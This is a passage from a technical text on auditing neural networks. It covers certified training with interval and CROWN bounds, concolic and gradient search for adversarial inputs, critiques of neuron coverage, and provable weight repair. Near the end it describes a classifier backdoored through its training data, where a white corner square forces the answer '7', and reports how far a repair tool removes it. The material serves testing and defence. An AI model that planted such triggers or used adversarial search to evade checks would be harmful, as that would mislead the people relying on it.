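- Compare a checksum of the verified file with one of the deployed file. If someone compressed the network, lowered its precision or converted it to another format after the proof, the proof is about a different network.
- Find out which hardware, software versions, precision and batch sizes the deployed system uses, and whether the proof covers rounding in that environment.
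- Look at the distance between the proved bound and the limit. Run the same inputs in several environments, and treat the property as undecided if the outputs differ by a comparable amount. A wide gap is good evidence for an honestly trained network, but if the supplier might have tampered with the weights, ask for a certificate that models rounding.
- Replay every counterexample on the deployed system.
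- Run a few thousand permitted inputs and check that every neuron's value lies within the verifier's bounds. A single value clearly outside them reveals an error. ACT includes a check of this kind and still gave incorrect answers, so passing it is only weak evidence.
- Give the verifier some false properties of the same network, such as "f is at most 1.5" for the two-input network. Include some whose counterexamples are hard to find, since an attack may catch the easy ones before the verifier attempts a proof.
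- Repeat the most important proofs with a second verifier that doesn't share code with the first. α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple, for example, both compute their bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, so a bug there could mislead both.
- If the report includes proof files, run an independent checker on them. If it doesn't, state in the audit that the result depends on the verifier's code, and give the exact version.

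## Training networks that are easier to verify

When Astrée raised false alarms on Airbus software, the engineers adjusted the analyser and left the flight-control code alone. With a neural network, it can be easier to change the network than the verifier, because training already changes every weight many thousands of times. In certified training, a developer adds the verifier's bounds to the quantity that training minimises.

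### The worst-case loss

Training minimises a loss, a number that grows when the network scores wrong labels highly compared with the right one. For a classifier with scores z and right label y, the usual loss is

log(1 + Σ exp(z_j - z_y)),

where the sum runs over every wrong label j. In 2018, Mirman and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues replaced the scores with interval bounds. For each training image, interval arithmetic gives every score a lower bound l and an upper bound u that hold for all inputs within ε of the image. The new loss combines the lowest possible score for the right label with the highest possible score for each wrong one:

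L_interval = log(1 + Σ exp(u_j - l_y)).

If l_y is greater than every u_j, the image is proved robust, so lowering this loss brings the network closer to a proof. The bounds are made of sums, products and ReLUs, so training software can compute their gradients in the usual way.

Training is unstable if it starts with this loss at full strength, so Gowal's team introduced it gradually (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*). They minimised κ·L_ordinary + (1 - κ)·L_interval, lowering κ from 1 to 0 while raising ε from 0 to its final value over hundreds of passes through the data.

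Such training can change a network's behaviour even when the network already has the desired property. Suppose the first layer of the two-input network computes y1 = w(x1 + x2) and y2 = w(x1 - x2), with w = 1 at the start. The interval bound on f is then 4w, and a suitable loss for "f is at most 2.5" is max(0, 4w - 2.5). Training lowers w to 0.625, where intervals prove the property, but this also lowers the output at (1, 0) from 2 to 1.25. The original network also had the property, and training was needed only because the interval bound of 4 was too loose to prove it.

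### Why loose bounds train better networks

A tighter bound should need less distortion. DeepPoly's bound on the same network is 3w, so w would only have to fall to 0.83. In practice, training with tighter bounds often gives worse results. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same small MNIST network with five relaxations at ε = 0.3. They measured tightness separately, by how much each relaxation could prove about one ordinarily trained network over a range of ε:

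| Relaxation used in training | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals only at unstable ReLUs) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| Intervals inside, CROWN for the final bound | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN / DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

They also proved that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best network for the tighter one certifies at least as many inputs as the best network for the looser one. Gradient descent must therefore be failing to find that network. They traced this failure to two properties of the bounds.

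One property that matters for training is continuity, which CROWN's bounds lack. CROWN switches the lower bound of an unstable ReLU between 0 and the ReLU's input, so the result can jump when a weight changes slightly. For example, suppose the network computes ReLU(x + w) + 1 for an input x in [-1, 1]. When w is 0 or slightly negative, CROWN's lower bound on the output is 1. As soon as w is positive, the bound drops to w, which is almost 0. A training step to raise the bound from there will increase w, although a tiny decrease would have restored the bound of 1. Interval bounds and DeepZ's bounds have no such jumps.

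DeepZ is hard to train with because its output bound depends on the weights in a complicated way, a problem called sensitivity. Its relaxation multiplies y by u/(u - l), where l and u are the bounds on y and both depend on the weights. If the first-layer weights shift along a line, the output bound becomes a ratio of polynomials whose degree can grow with every layer. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the degree can reach 60,000. Gradient descent easily gets stuck on such a function. With interval bounds, the output bound is only piecewise linear in the size of the shift.

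To test the effect of continuity more directly, Jovanović and colleagues loosened the interval bounds by a fixed amount at every ReLU, then made strictly tighter variants that contained jumps. The loosened version certified 80.0% of MNIST images. A variant with few jumps certified 81.8%, but one with a thousand times as many certified only 57.0%. This is good evidence that jumps can do more harm than tighter bounds do good, although the result varies with the network and dataset. They also tried to repair the existing relaxations, but fixing one property often worsened another, and none of the modified versions beat intervals.

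Tighter bounds can still help when combined with interval bounds. When Kaulen and colleagues retuned CROWN-IBP, which uses both CROWN and interval bounds during training, it reached 60.94% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, compared with 55.99% for interval bounds alone.

### Mixing attacks with intervals

The older way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which runs an attack on each training image and minimises the loss at the input it finds. An attack may miss the worst input, so its loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while L_interval is an upper bound. Networks trained on attacks alone resist attacks well but are very hard to verify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained such a network, which classified 88.23% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and withstood a standard set of attacks at 2/255 on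 73.26%. With up to 600 seconds per image, the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images.

Most of the leading methods combine the two losses. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average:

L = (1 - α)·L_attack + α·L_interval.

The weight α can be very small. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, varied it between 0.0005 and 0.05 in a related method. Reducing α raised ordinary accuracy. It also raised certified accuracy at first, but below a certain value of α, certified accuracy fell sharply.

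SABR instead computes interval bounds on a small box around the input that the attack finds. On the original two-input network, with w = 1, an attack might find (1, 0), where f is 2. A box a tenth as wide as the permitted region, shifted to stay inside it, has x1 between 0.8 and 1 and x2 between -0.1 and 0.1. On this box, the interval bound on f is 2.2, which is below 2.5, so training does not need to change the weights. Branch and bound can then prove the property for the whole region, as it did with three cases. The training loss is no longer sound, because it ignores most of the permitted inputs, but this does not weaken the final guarantee, which comes from a sound verifier run after training.

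Two methods from 2026 add a "teacher", a network that was trained on attacks and that the new network learns to imitate. In De Palma's CC-Dist, the new network imitates the teacher's internal activations. In AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, it learns to give the same output on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the clean one.

Training also affects which input features a proof relies on. Singh and colleagues report that proofs for ordinarily trained networks rely on spurious features. Certified training removed these but also some meaningful ones, while mixed training kept the meaningful features and removed some of the spurious ones.

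### The price on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is the usual benchmark for comparing these methods. A perturbation of 2/255 changes each colour value by less than 1% of its range, and 8/255 by about 3%. Large networks trained only for accuracy classify more than 95% of the unperturbed test images correctly. In the table, "accuracy" also means accuracy on unperturbed images, and developers train a separate network for each perturbation size:

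| Training method | Source | Accuracy, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Accuracy, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks only | Melis and colleagues | 88.67% | about 0% | 73.55% | about 0% |
| Intervals only | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18% | 55.99% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.15% | 64.44% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
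| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.59% | 64.43% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | Melis and colleagues | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

At 2/255, the AD-CERT network is about 9 points less accurate than its attack-trained teacher, which has the same architecture. At 8/255, it is almost 20 points less accurate and misclassifies nearly half of the unperturbed images. The gap to a large ordinary network is wider, partly because that network is larger. Ladner and colleagues' standard-width network has 66.04% certified accuracy at 2/255, slightly higher than any network in the table.

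SortNet has the best results at a perturbation size of 8/255, using a specialised architecture instead of ReLUs. It is 1-Lipschitz, which means its outputs cannot change by more than its input does. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this perturbation size.

Progress at 8/255 has nearly stopped for ReLU networks. Interval training had already reached 34.97% certified accuracy in 2021, less than one point below AD-CERT. At 2/255, newer methods have gained about 12 points over the 2021 figure of 52.85%. At 8/255, attacks fail on 36.69% of the images for the AD-CERT network, so a better verifier could raise its certified accuracy of 35.84% by at most 0.85 points without retraining.

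Differences of a percentage point or less between methods mean little. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings, it certified 59.80% at 2/255, well below the 64.43% De Palma reported. Many published figures are too high because researchers in this field commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues followed this practice to make their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with settings chosen on separate images. In the repeated experiments, every method gave worse combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy at 2/255.

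### What interval analysis can express

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader et al., 2019) proves that intervals can still be precise enough to certify accurate networks. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any error δ above 0, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function and whose interval bounds, on every box in the region, lie within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum.

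The proof builds the function's value from steps of height δ/2. Each step is a small subnetwork that outputs 0 where the function is clearly below a certain level and 1 where it is clearly above. Suppose the function ranges from 3 to 5 on some box. Steps with levels well below 3 output 1, and those with levels well above 5 output 0. Interval analysis gives each step in between a range of 0 to 1, so the total covers the range from 3 to 5. Only the few steps with levels near 3 or 5 add error.

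Mirman and colleagues showed in 2021 that for some functions, no network has exact interval bounds on every box. One such function is |x|. The obvious network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x), has interval bounds of 0 and 2 on [-1, 1], although |x| never exceeds 1 there. Every other ReLU network for |x| also has inexact bounds on some interval. The interval upper bound on a sum is exact only if a single input maximises every term at once. For this to hold on small intervals to the left of zero, to the right of it and across it, every term that varies near zero must itself be V-shaped. The same argument applies to each earlier layer, back to the first, where each neuron's sum is a straight line in x and so can't be V-shaped.

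The two results are compatible because one allows an error of δ and the other allows none. For |x| on [-1, 1], reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 200 steps and reducing it to 0.001 takes about 2,000, but no finite number of steps eliminates it. A small error is harmless when the true output stays some distance from the limit to be proved. The practical difficulty is that the theorem proves only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. Jovanović and colleagues note that trained networks remain far from this theoretical limit.

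### Could a language model be trained this way?

To apply certified training to a finished language model, the developer would have to continue training its weights, or start again, calculating bounds at every training step. This would make the model easier to verify only for the kind of specification used in training. For text, that specification might be a box around the embeddings of a sentence's paraphrases, which would have the usual weaknesses of such boxes.

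The loss of ability would probably be severe. On a reduced-size version of ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 labels, one of De Palma's CC-Dist networks classified 28.17% of images correctly, compared with 40.30% for its teacher. The average certified accuracy was 14.12%, at a perturbation of only 1/255. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens for every token it writes. The image results don't predict an exact figure for language, but they give no reason to expect a smaller loss.

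Architecture is another obstacle. *Position* (2025) notes that, until very recently, training with propagated bounds worked for only a few kinds of network. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, use an operation called attention, which multiplies parts of the input by one another. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that attention therefore has no overall limit on how fast its output can change, which means it has no Lipschitz constant. Designers can replace attention and the other parts that lack a Lipschitz constant with versions that have one, as in a model called LipsFormer, but such changes have so far been more useful for stabilising training than for certification. Brau and colleagues know of no Transformer certified at perturbations comparable to those for convolutional image networks. Size alone may not be the barrier, since a 2026 design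 called LipNeXt extends Lipschitz-based certification to image models with billions of parameters.

Attempts with text have been much smaller. Brau and colleagues describe a first step by Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), who limited how much each layer's output can change per edit to the text. One run of the network is then enough to certify that up to some number of edits can't change its answer. Casadio and colleagues used boxes around paraphrases to train only a small classifier, not the much larger model that supplies its embeddings.

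For now, a developer could more realistically use certified training on a small classifier that screens a language model's inputs than on the language model itself. Retraining the classifier takes little compute, and the language model keeps its abilities because it is not retrained. An auditor should ask for both the classifier's ordinary accuracy and its certified accuracy, measured on examples that were not used to choose the training settings.

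## Searching for failures with symbolic execution and coverage

An auditor who can't prove a property, or who suspects that it is false, can search for a counterexample. Software testers already do this with the help of symbolic execution and coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run. Researchers have adapted both to neural networks, with limited success.

### Paths through a ReLU network

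On a ReLU network, symbolic execution follows one activation pattern at a time. For each ReLU with input y, it adds y > 0 to the path condition if the ReLU is on and y ≤ 0 if it is off. Because the network is linear once the pattern is fixed, these are linear inequalities in the network's inputs, and the output is a linear formula in those inputs.

In the two-input network, the input (1, 0) gives y1 = 1 and y2 = 1, so both ReLUs are on:

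path condition: x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 - x2 > 0
output: f = 2·x1

To look for a failure on this path, a tester adds the failure condition to the inequalities. For the property "f is at most 2.5", the tester adds 2·x1 > 2.5, which has no solution because x1 is at most 1. To reach a different path, the tester negates one of the conditions. Keeping x1 + x2 > 0 and changing the second condition to x1 - x2 ≤ 0 gives inputs such as (0.2, 0.6), where only the first ReLU is on and the output is 0.8.

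The number of paths grows quickly. With two inputs and one layer of n ReLUs, each ReLU switches along a straight line, and n lines cut the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n - 1)/2 regions. If there are at least n inputs, all 2^n patterns can occur:

| ReLUs in one layer | Most patterns with 2 inputs | Most patterns with at least as many inputs as ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 56 | 1,024 |
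| 30 | 466 | about 1.1 billion |
| 100 | 5,051 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

Later layers can divide each region further. An image has hundreds or thousands of inputs, so a tester can explore only a tiny fraction of the paths and has to choose them well.

### Staying on one path

DeepCheck, a 2018 tool by Gopinath and colleagues, avoids path explosion by following only the path that a given image takes. It treats one pixel as a symbol, fixes the other 783, and uses a solver to search for a pixel value that keeps the activation pattern but changes the label. The test network was a digit classifier with 784 inputs, four layers of ten neurons, and 92% accuracy. For each of ten MNIST images, DeepCheck found at least one pixel that could change the label by itself. The images of a 2, a 3 and a 6 each had one such pixel, and the image of a 7 had 47.

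To find these pixels sooner, DeepCheck multiplies each pixel's value by its coefficient in the formula for the predicted label's score, and tries the pixels with the highest results first. For the image of a 3, this took 21 attempts, compared with 346 when scanning from the top left corner. For nine of the ten images, the four highest-ranked pixels included a pair that could change the label together, so the tool needed at most six queries to find one. These results come from ten images and one tiny network, so they are weak evidence about other classifiers. DeepCheck also misses any failure that requires a ReLU to switch on or off.

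In *NEUROSPF*, Usman, Noller and colleagues (2021) connected neural networks to Symbolic PathFinder, an existing tool for Java programs. NeuroSPF translates a network into Java and lets the user mark pixels as symbolic, or weights if the aim is repair. In a demonstration with one symbolic pixel, it took 54 seconds to find that raising the pixel from 0 to 218, on a scale up to 255, changed the network's label from 8 to 9. Even running a network in NeuroSPF is slow. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 890,000 parameters took 0.1 seconds to label 100 images in its original form and 32 minutes inside NeuroSPF. Usman and colleagues expect that making all inputs symbolic "will likely not scale".

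### Moving between paths

*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepConcolic, which does move between paths. It works through a list of targets, such as "some test must switch this neuron on". For each target, it picks the existing test that comes closest to meeting it. It then keeps the ReLUs in all earlier layers as they are, flips the target neuron's state, and uses a linear-programming solver to find the input nearest to that test that satisfies these conditions.

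Starting from a single image, DeepConcolic generated tests that activated 97.60% of the neurons in an MNIST network and 84.98% of those in a CIFAR-10 network. Of these tests, 13.93% for MNIST and 0.79% for CIFAR-10 were adversarial examples, meaning that the network labelled them differently from a nearby image whose label was known. An image counted as nearby if no pixel differed by more than 0.3 of its range, though some of the adversarial examples differed by as little as 1/255.

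These percentages depend heavily on how the tool measures distance. When it counted changed pixels instead of measuring the largest change to any pixel, the rates became 0.53% for MNIST and 5.59% for CIFAR-10, which reverses the order of the two networks. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat such a rate as a measure of a network's robustness. The tool also has practical limits. The experiments allowed up to 12 hours per run, and *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) notes that DeepConcolic accepts only feed-forward classifiers.

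### A concolic tester for Transformers

Transformers are harder to treat symbolically because their paths don't reduce to linear formulas. Attention multiplies parts of the input by one another and applies softmax, which exponentiates a row of scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving positive weights that add up to 1. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver that can't handle the exponentials directly, so its tester computes each one as an ordinary number from the current input and ignores how that number would change with a different input. This makes the formulas approximate, so the tester runs the original network on every input the solver proposes and reports only those that actually change the label.

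Most of the branches in attention come from how software computes softmax. To avoid numbers too large to store, the program first subtracts the largest score in each row, which it finds through a series of comparisons. In a toy example by Hong and colleagues, the inputs are 2 and 1, and the tester replaces the 2 with a symbol v. One comparison is 12 > 6v + 6, which is false at v = 2. The tester then uses the solver to find a value that makes it true. The solver returns v = -3, which changes the label from 9 to 8.

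Subtracting the largest score doesn't change the result of softmax, so both sides of such a branch compute the same function, unlike the two sides of a ReLU. Crossing the branch does change which part of the input gets the most weight, so a change of label is plausible but not certain.

One image produces many untried branches, and the tester ranks them by

priority = (1 - α)·log(influence) - α·log(path length),

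apart from small constants that avoid the logarithm of zero. Influence is an estimate of how much the neurons involved affect the prediction, based on SHAP, a method for attributing an output to the values that produced it. Path length matters because long path conditions take the solver longer.

Hong and colleagues tested five CIFAR-10 classifiers on the first 100 test images, with a limit of 900 seconds per image. The budget was one "pixel", which here means one of the three colour values of a single pixel. They compared the tester with differential evolution, a black-box search that repeatedly recombines its best candidates and sees only the network's outputs:

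| Network | Parameters | Labels changed by concolic tester | Labels changed by black-box search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer | 395,609 | 46 | 4 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 396,769 | 54 | 8 |
| Transformer, 8 blocks | 108,262 | 40 | 9 |
| ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 85 | 21 |
| VGG16 | 15.0 million | 75 | 33 |
| All 500 pairs | | 300 (60%) | 75 (15%) |

ResNet18 and VGG16 are convolutional networks, so the results for Transformers come only from small models. Any change from the network's original label counts as a success, even if that label was wrong.

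Hong and colleagues compared ranking branches with taking them in the order they arose, using the two-layer Transformer and a limit of 1,800 seconds. Ranking raised the number of successes from 56 to 60 out of 100 and cut the median time from 467.7 to 230.1 seconds. These times exclude the time spent calculating influence.

Influence seems to have contributed little to this gain. With α = 1, which ignores influence and prefers short paths, the tester also succeeded on 60 images, with a median of 238.5 seconds. With α = 0, which uses influence alone, it succeeded on only 40.

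### The gradient baseline

A black-box search is a weak baseline for a tester that reads the weights, because anyone who has the weights can also compute the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each input. This takes only a few times as much computation as running the network. Hong and colleagues did not compare their tester with a gradient search, so their results don't establish which of the two an auditor should prefer.

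On any path through a ReLU network, the gradient consists of the coefficients in the linear formula for the output. A gradient search therefore uses much of the same information as DeepCheck but doesn't need a solver. At (0.5, 0) in the two-input network, the gradient of f is (2, 0), and following it leads to (1, 0), where f reaches its maximum of 2.

Gradient search also scales better. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) used a solver for MNIST networks with a few hundred neurons, and each call took 0.5 to 0.9 seconds. For VGG16 on full-size photographs, they switched to a gradient search because it could handle millions of neurons. Depending on the settings, 10.5% to 14.6% of the tests it produced were adversarial examples.

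An even simpler baseline for the one-value budget is to change one colour value at a time and try every level it can take. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and an ordinary image file stores each as one of 256 levels, so this takes 786,432 runs of the network, or about 79 passes through the test set. The search finds every failure within the budget among images that such a file can store, or proves that there are none. The 60% success rate is therefore better evidence that concolic testing can work on a Transformer at all than that it is a good way to find such failures.

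Symbolic methods have an advantage where the gradient gives no direction. At (-0.5, 0), both ReLUs are off and the gradient is zero, so a gradient search doesn't move. A concolic tester negates y1 ≤ 0 and immediately gets an input that switches the first ReLU on. Restarting the gradient search from random points also solves the problem here, since both ReLUs are off in only a quarter of the input box. Attention may cause harder cases. Hong and colleagues cite work by Jain and Dutta, who found that softmax can hide useful gradients in image Transformers. A fair test of the concolic method would use such networks and give a gradient search with restarts the same amount of time.

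### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software often measure the share of statements or branches that their tests execute. For a neural network this is nearly useless, because almost any input runs all the code. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one test) / (all neurons),

where t is a threshold that the tester chooses. With t = 0.75, the 10,000 MNIST test images together covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. This suggested that an ordinary test set leaves much of a network's behaviour unexamined. The DeepXplore tool altered images to activate new neurons and, at the same time, to make several similar networks disagree about the label.

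The two-input network shows that full coverage can mean little. With t = 0, the single test (0.1, 0) switches on both ReLUs, so coverage is 100%. The output is only 0.2, and the test doesn't show that f can exceed 1.5. Larger networks have the same problem, and Sun, Huang and colleagues observe that a few training images can be enough for 100% coverage.

The result also depends on the threshold t. *DeepGauge* (2018) noted that different neurons have very different typical outputs, so one threshold can't suit them all. It proposed finer measures, such as dividing each neuron's range on the training data into sections and counting how many sections the tests reach. Sun, Huang and colleagues adapted a stricter criterion from avionics software. It requires a pair of tests between which one neuron changes state, the others in its layer keep their states, and a chosen neuron in the next layer also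 changes state.

These measures are useful for finding failures only if tests with higher coverage find more of them. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this on eight image classifiers and steering models. They took two standard gradient attacks and added a term that rewards activating a wider range of neurons, then generated 2,095 test suites with different settings. Across 64 combinations, they calculated how coverage correlated with three qualities of a test suite:

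| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread over output labels | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Trying to increase coverage thus tended to produce stranger images and often found fewer failures. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that these are correlations. They warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, but they do not call it useless.

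*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already suggested that the earlier successes came from searching for adversarial examples rather than from raising coverage. Adversarial examples lie almost everywhere in the space that the coverage criteria divide up, so a search aimed at them will succeed whether or not it raises coverage.

### Replies to the critics

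One defence of coverage-driven testing is that it finds different failures from gradient attacks. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* and confirmed that coverage-driven methods were less effective. But they found that retraining a network on gradient attacks did not fix the failures that coverage-driven methods had found. An auditor who runs only gradient attacks may therefore miss a kind of failure, and retraining the network on those attacks may not remove it.

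In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC) as a better measure that needs no threshold. It measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary over the tests and how they vary together. For a layer of m neurons, it adds up the absolute values of all the variances and covariances and divides by m². The score is the total over all layers.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, object that this score doesn't behave like coverage, because adding tests can lower it. Suppose two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and -10, so the variance is 100. Adding two more tests, with outputs 5 and -5, lowers it to 62.5, although the larger suite includes both of the original tests. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with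 outputs 5 and -5 come first, the final score is 62.5, and if they come last, it is 100. In experiments on real networks, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

A more promising alternative is to measure coverage of the inputs. Kim and colleagues describe Input Domain Coverage, which uses a second network to summarise each input as a few features and counts how many combinations of these features the tests include. They report that this measure correlates strongly with finding faults. However, it can only count features that the second network has learned to represent.

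It is still unclear how coverage relates to the goals of testing, or whether coverage-guided methods carry over to other tasks and models. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a review of 89 studies, lists both as open challenges.

Neuron coverage is hard to apply to language models because a text of 1,000 tokens gives each neuron 1,000 chances to pass the threshold. If a neuron passes it on 1% of tokens, independently of one another, a single such text has a more than 99.99% chance of covering it. A few documents with no dangerous requests could therefore bring coverage close to its maximum. Hong and colleagues mention MNCOVER, a 2022 measure for language-processing Transformers that tracks how tests exercise the attention layers instead. Before relying on any such score, an auditor should check whether higher scores go with more failures found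 for the same number of tests. A list of request types, languages and conversation lengths, with a count of the combinations tested, is easier to interpret.

### When to use these methods

Symbolic execution is rarely the best first choice for a network. If the network is small enough for symbolic execution to explore every path, a complete verifier can cover the same paths with fewer cases and return a proof. If the network is large, a gradient search can try many more inputs in the same time. A concolic tester is worth a limited run when gradient searches stall, or when ordinary code surrounds the network. For example, a program may reject some inputs and round others before passing them on. A gradient gives no useful direction through rounding or an if-statement, but a concolic tester can record which branch an input took and look for an input that takes the other.

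Neuron coverage is most useful when it is low. If no test activates a certain group of neurons, an auditor can look for training examples that do, and may discover a type of input that the test set lacks. High coverage is not evidence of safety, and an audit shouldn't present it as such.

A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the black-box search failed on 425 of the 500 pairs, but the concolic tester changed the label in 236 of those. The concolic tester also missed some cases that it could solve with more time. For the two-layer Transformer, it succeeded on 54 images with a limit of 900 seconds and on 60 with a limit of 1,800.

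If 10,000 independent random samples from a distribution of inputs produce no failure, the failure rate on that distribution is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't show how the network behaves on the worst input. It also doesn't apply to a directed search, because the inputs are not a random sample.

An auditor can estimate how good a search is by planting failures in a model and counting how many the search finds. SoundnessBench uses planted failures to test verifiers. If a search finds 18 of 20 planted failures, finding none in the real model is stronger evidence that none exist than if it had found only two, though only for failures similar to the planted ones. The audit should report the share of planted failures found, along with the search method, the permitted changes to the input, the number of restarts and the time limit.

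## Repairing a network's weights with guarantees

When a search finds an input that the network gets wrong, the developer wants to correct the error without breaking anything else. Retraining is slow and needs the original training data, which the developer may no longer have. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a few new examples, is faster but can make the network worse at what it learned before. Neither method guarantees that the failure will go away. If it remains, the developer can't tell whether no repair exists or whether other training settings would have worked.

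Provable repair treats fixing a network as an optimisation problem. The developer lists the inputs the network gets wrong, with the outputs it should give, and the inputs it must continue to get right. The developer also chooses how to measure the size of a change to the weights. A solver then looks for the smallest change that meets every requirement.

### A repair by hand

The two-input network's output is f = v1·ReLU(y1) + v2·ReLU(y2), where the weights v1 and v2 are both 1. Suppose f(1, 0), which is 2, should be 1.5. Both ReLUs output 1 at this input, so the repaired weights must satisfy v1 + v2 = 1.5. If the size of a repair is the largest change to any single weight, the smallest repair lowers both weights by 0.25.

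This repair has a side effect. At (1, 1) the ReLUs output 2 and 0, so f is 2·v1, which also falls from 2 to 1.5. The developer can add f(1, 1) = 2 as a requirement, but then the whole change falls on v2, and f(1, -1) drops to 1:

| Value to keep | v1, v2 | f(1, 0) | f(1, 1) | f(1, -1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75, 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| f(1, 1) = 2 | 1, 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| f(1, -1) = 2 | 0.5, 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
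| Both | No repair exists | | | |

Keeping both values requires v1 = v2 = 1, which brings f(1, 0) back to 2. A repair is possible in the first layer. Setting y1 = 0.75·x1 + 1.25·x2 and y2 = 0.75·x1 - 1.25·x2 makes f(1, 0) equal 1.5 and keeps both corners at 2. However, f(-1, 1) rises from 0 to 0.5. The repair was not required to preserve that value because the input was on neither list.

### Why fault localisation is weaker in a network

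Comparing which statements failing and passing tests execute doesn't work for a network, where nearly every input uses every weight. A tool has to compare how much each weight contributes instead. Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, give each weight w the score

(average of |a·w| over failing inputs) - (average of |a·w| over passing inputs),

where a is the value that the weight multiplies. If (1, 0) fails and (1, 1) passes, v1 scores 1 - 2 = -1 and v2 scores 1 - 0 = 1. The score correctly picks v2, the weight that has to change. If (1, -1) also passes, both weights score 0 and the method gives no guidance.

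Many different weight changes can correct the same failure, so the neurons that contribute most to it may not be the best ones to change. In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied language models that write code for outdated versions of software libraries. They ranked neurons by their contribution to each failure, then calculated a repair that could change every neuron in the chosen layers. On average, the top-ranked neurons and those that contributed most to the repair overlapped by only 15% to 20%, measured as a share of the two sets combined. The overlap never exceeded 29% in 1,332 samples, though unrelated sets would overlap by about 2%.

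The choice of neurons can still matter. With the same repair procedure on one 8-billion-parameter model, Gu and colleagues' ranking led to working code on 75.9% of tasks, compared with 53.6% and 54.5% for two rankings based on gradients. On a 9-billion-parameter model, the three rankings did about equally well. Localisation therefore helps decide where to try a repair, but an auditor shouldn't accept a list of "faulty neurons" as an explanation of the failure.

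### Search and constraint solving

Arachne, a tool by Sohn, Kang and Yoo, adapts search-based program repair to neural networks. It selects weights that strongly affect the failing outputs, then tests many candidate sets of values at once, moving them towards the best found so far. A candidate scores well if it corrects failures and preserves correct outputs. The developer can check the result by running the network on the listed inputs, but a repair may exist even if the search finds none.

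NNrepair finds new weights with a constraint solver. It treats the changes to a few suspicious weights as unknowns and runs failing and passing inputs through the network to produce the constraints. For a repair in the last layer, the constraints require the right label to have the highest score. For a hidden layer, there is no known correct output, so NNrepair requires an activation pattern that correctly classified inputs of the same label usually share. Matching this pattern makes the right label likely but doesn't guarantee it.

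To keep the constraints solvable, NNrepair repairs each label separately and then combines the resulting networks. A last-layer repair guarantees the right label for the inputs used to build it, but this guarantee may not hold for the combined network. For last-layer repairs, Usman and colleagues used only five failing inputs and five weights per label, because the constraints often had no solution with larger numbers.

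Usman and colleagues got their best result on a digit classifier with a backdoor, a hidden flaw planted through the training data. A white square in the corner of an image made the classifier answer "7". The repair raised accuracy on images with the square from 10.38% to 55.94%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 98.63% to 95.52%. On a similar CIFAR-10 network, accuracy with the square rose only from 15.89% to 19.66%. When they instead tried to raise accuracy on ordinary images, the largest gain was 0.20 percentage points. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because they tried several ways of combining the networks and reported the one that did best on the test images.

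### Separating activations from values

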